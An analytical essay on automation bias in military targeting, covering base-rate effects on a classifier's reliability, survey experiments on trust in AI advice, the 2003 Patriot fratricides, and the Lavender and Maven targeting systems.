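| Share of objects that are targets | Targets flagged, per 10,000 objects | Other objects flagged | "Target" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A crew that trained on a range where half the objects were targets would rightly learn to believe nearly every target call. If the crew then moved to a district where only one object in a hundred was a target, about five target calls in six would be wrong, even though the machine had not changed. More practice on the range would strengthen the crew's misplaced trust. Correcting it requires telling the crew how common targets are in the new district.

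The crew should not ignore the machine there, since they would miss the 95 targets it finds. They also have good reason to trust its reports of no target, because only about one in 1,900 of them is wrong. But they need a second check before they fire. If another sensor, equally accurate and with independent errors, also reports a target, the chance that a target is there rises from 16% to about 78%.

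An operator can supply that second check only by forming his own view. If he simply agrees with the word "target" on the screen, the chance remains 16%, even if the rules require human approval. Automation bias is dangerous because it removes this independent judgement.

### What people do with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI affects this judgement. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. Participants practised five times with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they saw an adviser's identification and could change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described the adviser as a human analyst or an algorithm, whether they described it as extensively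 tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted chance that people changed their answer was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. When only familiarity was measured, the chance rose more sharply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If so, a short course on AI could make operators trust a system too much, and they would need a longer one to become careful.

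That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall at the end of the curve could mean that experts reject bad advice or that they reject good advice too. Few participants were near that end. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing a particular weapon, since someone may understand neural networks well without knowing which civilian radars a seeker mistakes for military ones.

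Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm less than half as often as the civilians. The predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and views and knowledge of AI.

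This is encouraging for governments that rely on training, but it does not show which part of the cadets' education helped. Their AI background scores were much higher than the civilians', yet those scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians, which is close to what guessing would produce. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, but cadets may be more reluctant to change a decision. The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier.

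The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between a tested adviser and an untested one. This difference is better evidence about calibration than the previous result. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' trust had better resolution. This is somewhat reassuring for armed forces that pass test results on to their crews, provided the results hold where the crews will fight.

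Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice almost as often as civilians did, in about 44% of the trials counted compared with 45%. They treat this as algorithm aversion, but the figure probably overstates it. With five easier rounds per person and AI advice in four of nine conditions, 236 cadets would have received such advice about 524 times, which is close to the 516 trials counted. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer when the algorithm agreed.

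None of these participants was tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. They were future officers, while the people who watch a weapon's screen all night are often enlisted soldiers. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything the adviser had missed.

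Two features of the task may have made automation bias look rarer than it is in military use. The adviser was wrong about half the time, whereas armed forces try to field systems that are nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a weapon's crew may see the machine's label first and never form a separate opinion. But the fear of killing a comrade might make a crew more careful than a student taking a survey.

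### Whether explanations help

Seeing a machine's reasons should help an operator notice bad ones, but experiments with explanations give mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct.

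*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a more favourable result. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze unaided, but made little difference when checking saved little effort.

The two results are consistent if people use an explanation to check an answer when checking is easy, and otherwise treat the explanation as a sign of competence. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other research. They report that the best designs make people question a system's output and verify it independently, while explanations that are simplistic or demand a lot of thought can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

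Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 participants, using designs that, for example, required an initial decision or made people wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them least. An army could order its crews to use an interface they dislike, but the delay would be a harder problem when a missile is approaching.

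For weapons, an explanation is also only as useful as the facts the crew can compare it with. Suppose a screen labels a track as a missile because it is fast, descending towards the battery and silent when asked to identify itself. All of this may be true and convincing, but the crew still needs to know how many friendly aircraft fit the same description.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist, including an investigation for the Army after the 2003 incidents.

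The Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. There, almost anything approaching would be hostile, and the risk of a mistake was worth taking. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a track is much harder to classify. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode.

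This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. According to Hawley, the Army was pleased with its performance and began to rely on the mode without good reason, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he summarised the research on people and automation in a paper for the air-defence community and advised caution, but the Army reduced its crews' experience and training.

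On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying directly at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification query, received no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes that the crew could not see on the screen:

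- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
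- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry nevertheless described them as fully trained. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's inquiry found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew did what they had been trained to do, and that training contributed to the shootdown.

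Crews had other signs that the system made mistakes. An account in the AI Incident Database describes operators seeing false ballistic missiles on their screens, some caused by friendly aircraft and some by nothing at all. Once, a technician from the manufacturer ran into a command post shouting at the operators not to shoot. The operators did not fully trust the system and wondered whether the tracks were real, but this general doubt did not help them decide about a particular track.

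After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

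The safeguard failed because one person did not know, or did not remember, what mode the weapons were in. To avoid the mistake, he needed to know one fact about how the system would respond to an order, not how the radar's software worked. He was expecting an attack at the time, and the case suggests that operators can easily lose this kind of functional understanding under pressure, even though it is easy to teach in a classroom.

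The official inquiry blamed the soldiers more than Hawley does. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's findings that two batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release a public summary, which gave no details of the violations. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and says that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Without details of the violations, outsiders cannot tell how far the inquiry's account conflicts with Hawley's.

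The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, since none of the nine it engaged caused damage or deaths. But the Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

At that ratio, the classifier in the earlier example would be right about once in every 200 calls. The Patriot did far better, and was right in nine of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, or about 82%. The other two hit friendly aircraft, even though the system fired at only a tiny fraction of the friendly aircraft in the sky. Crews who knew only that the machine rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile would have trusted each engagement too much.

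### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the second incident, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in the campaign. Hawley notes that permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles arrived. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

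The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system. It also recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control. The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

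He found much else unchanged 14 years later. The Army had not lengthened training substantially, and its personnel system still reassigned people before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when something unexpected happened. He thought rote drills had left the crews as brittle as the software, able to handle only what they had rehearsed.

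Hawley's investigation began with an email from a general who asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley does not think training can fully solve this problem. People are poor at watching a machine that almost never fails, and slow to work out what is happening when it does. He also rejects the idea that automation lets an army manage with less expert crews, because crews need a deep knowledge of the system to know when to step in.

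### Lavender and the speed of human approval

Similar questions arise about systems that only recommend targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it heavily despite knowing that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

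The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify every target. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. They say this in a footnote and don't address the wider controversy, so it doesn't fully rebut the officers' accounts.

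Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Even by the officers' account, it recommended people as targets, humans approved the recommendations, and aircrews or others carried out the attacks. It is relevant here because autonomous weapons remove or reduce the safeguard of human approval, and the accounts disagree about how much protection that safeguard provided.

If the officers are right, the check did little to catch errors, because confirming that a target was male would not have caught any man wrongly marked. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The analysts' own investigations should have caught many of these errors if the army is right. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct without the records of individual decisions, which the army has not published.

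If Kahn and colleagues are right, training the operators to judge the system's reliability more accurately would not have solved the problem. An analyst may know exactly how often a system errs and still approve its recommendations, because his commanders set the standard he has to apply and have decided to accept that many errors.

The number of targets can also make the check less thorough. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Some of the time saved was surely clerical work, which can be cut without harm. But if a smaller staff handles the same number of targets, each person has less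 time to question each one.

### More training, tighter limits or judgement before launch

Governments that rely on existing law and training can cite the West Point results and the obvious faults in the Patriot crews' preparation. The American delegate in Geneva who called automation bias a challenge for personnel was partly right, because an army that taught its soldiers to trust the system can also teach them to question it. But Hawley's account shows that a well-funded army can leave known faults uncorrected for a long time. He adds that air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement of "positive human control", similar to the policy the Pentagon now applies to autonomous weapons. According to him, officials claimed to meet this requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

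Supporters of international limits can cite the same events. Safe corridors and narrower missile criteria would have protected the Tornado even if the crew had trusted the system completely, because these measures don't depend on anyone staying alert. Limits on where a weapon operates can also raise the share of objects it encounters that are real targets, which makes each "target" call more reliable without any change to the machine. But limits also reduce a weapon's military usefulness, as the Air Force's order showed, since the Patriot batteries stopped hitting friendly aircraft partly because they stopped firing.

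Experience with the Patriot also supports Roff and Danks's argument that a good record in familiar conditions is a poor reason for trust in new ones. Hawley likewise thinks that crews should build trust gradually, through experience and difficult cases, and that this trust will always be specific to the situation. But he calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", and he doubts that anyone can say what adequate training for it would be.

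He does not conclude that armies should give up such systems. A crew that insisted on checking each track would be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and trusting the system too little could lead to more deaths than trusting it too much. But the human supervisor adds little protection in those conditions, so most of the judgement has to come before the switch to automatic. A commander has to ask which friendly or civilian aircraft could meet the machine's criteria that night, and whether he would still switch if nobody were going to catch its mistakes.
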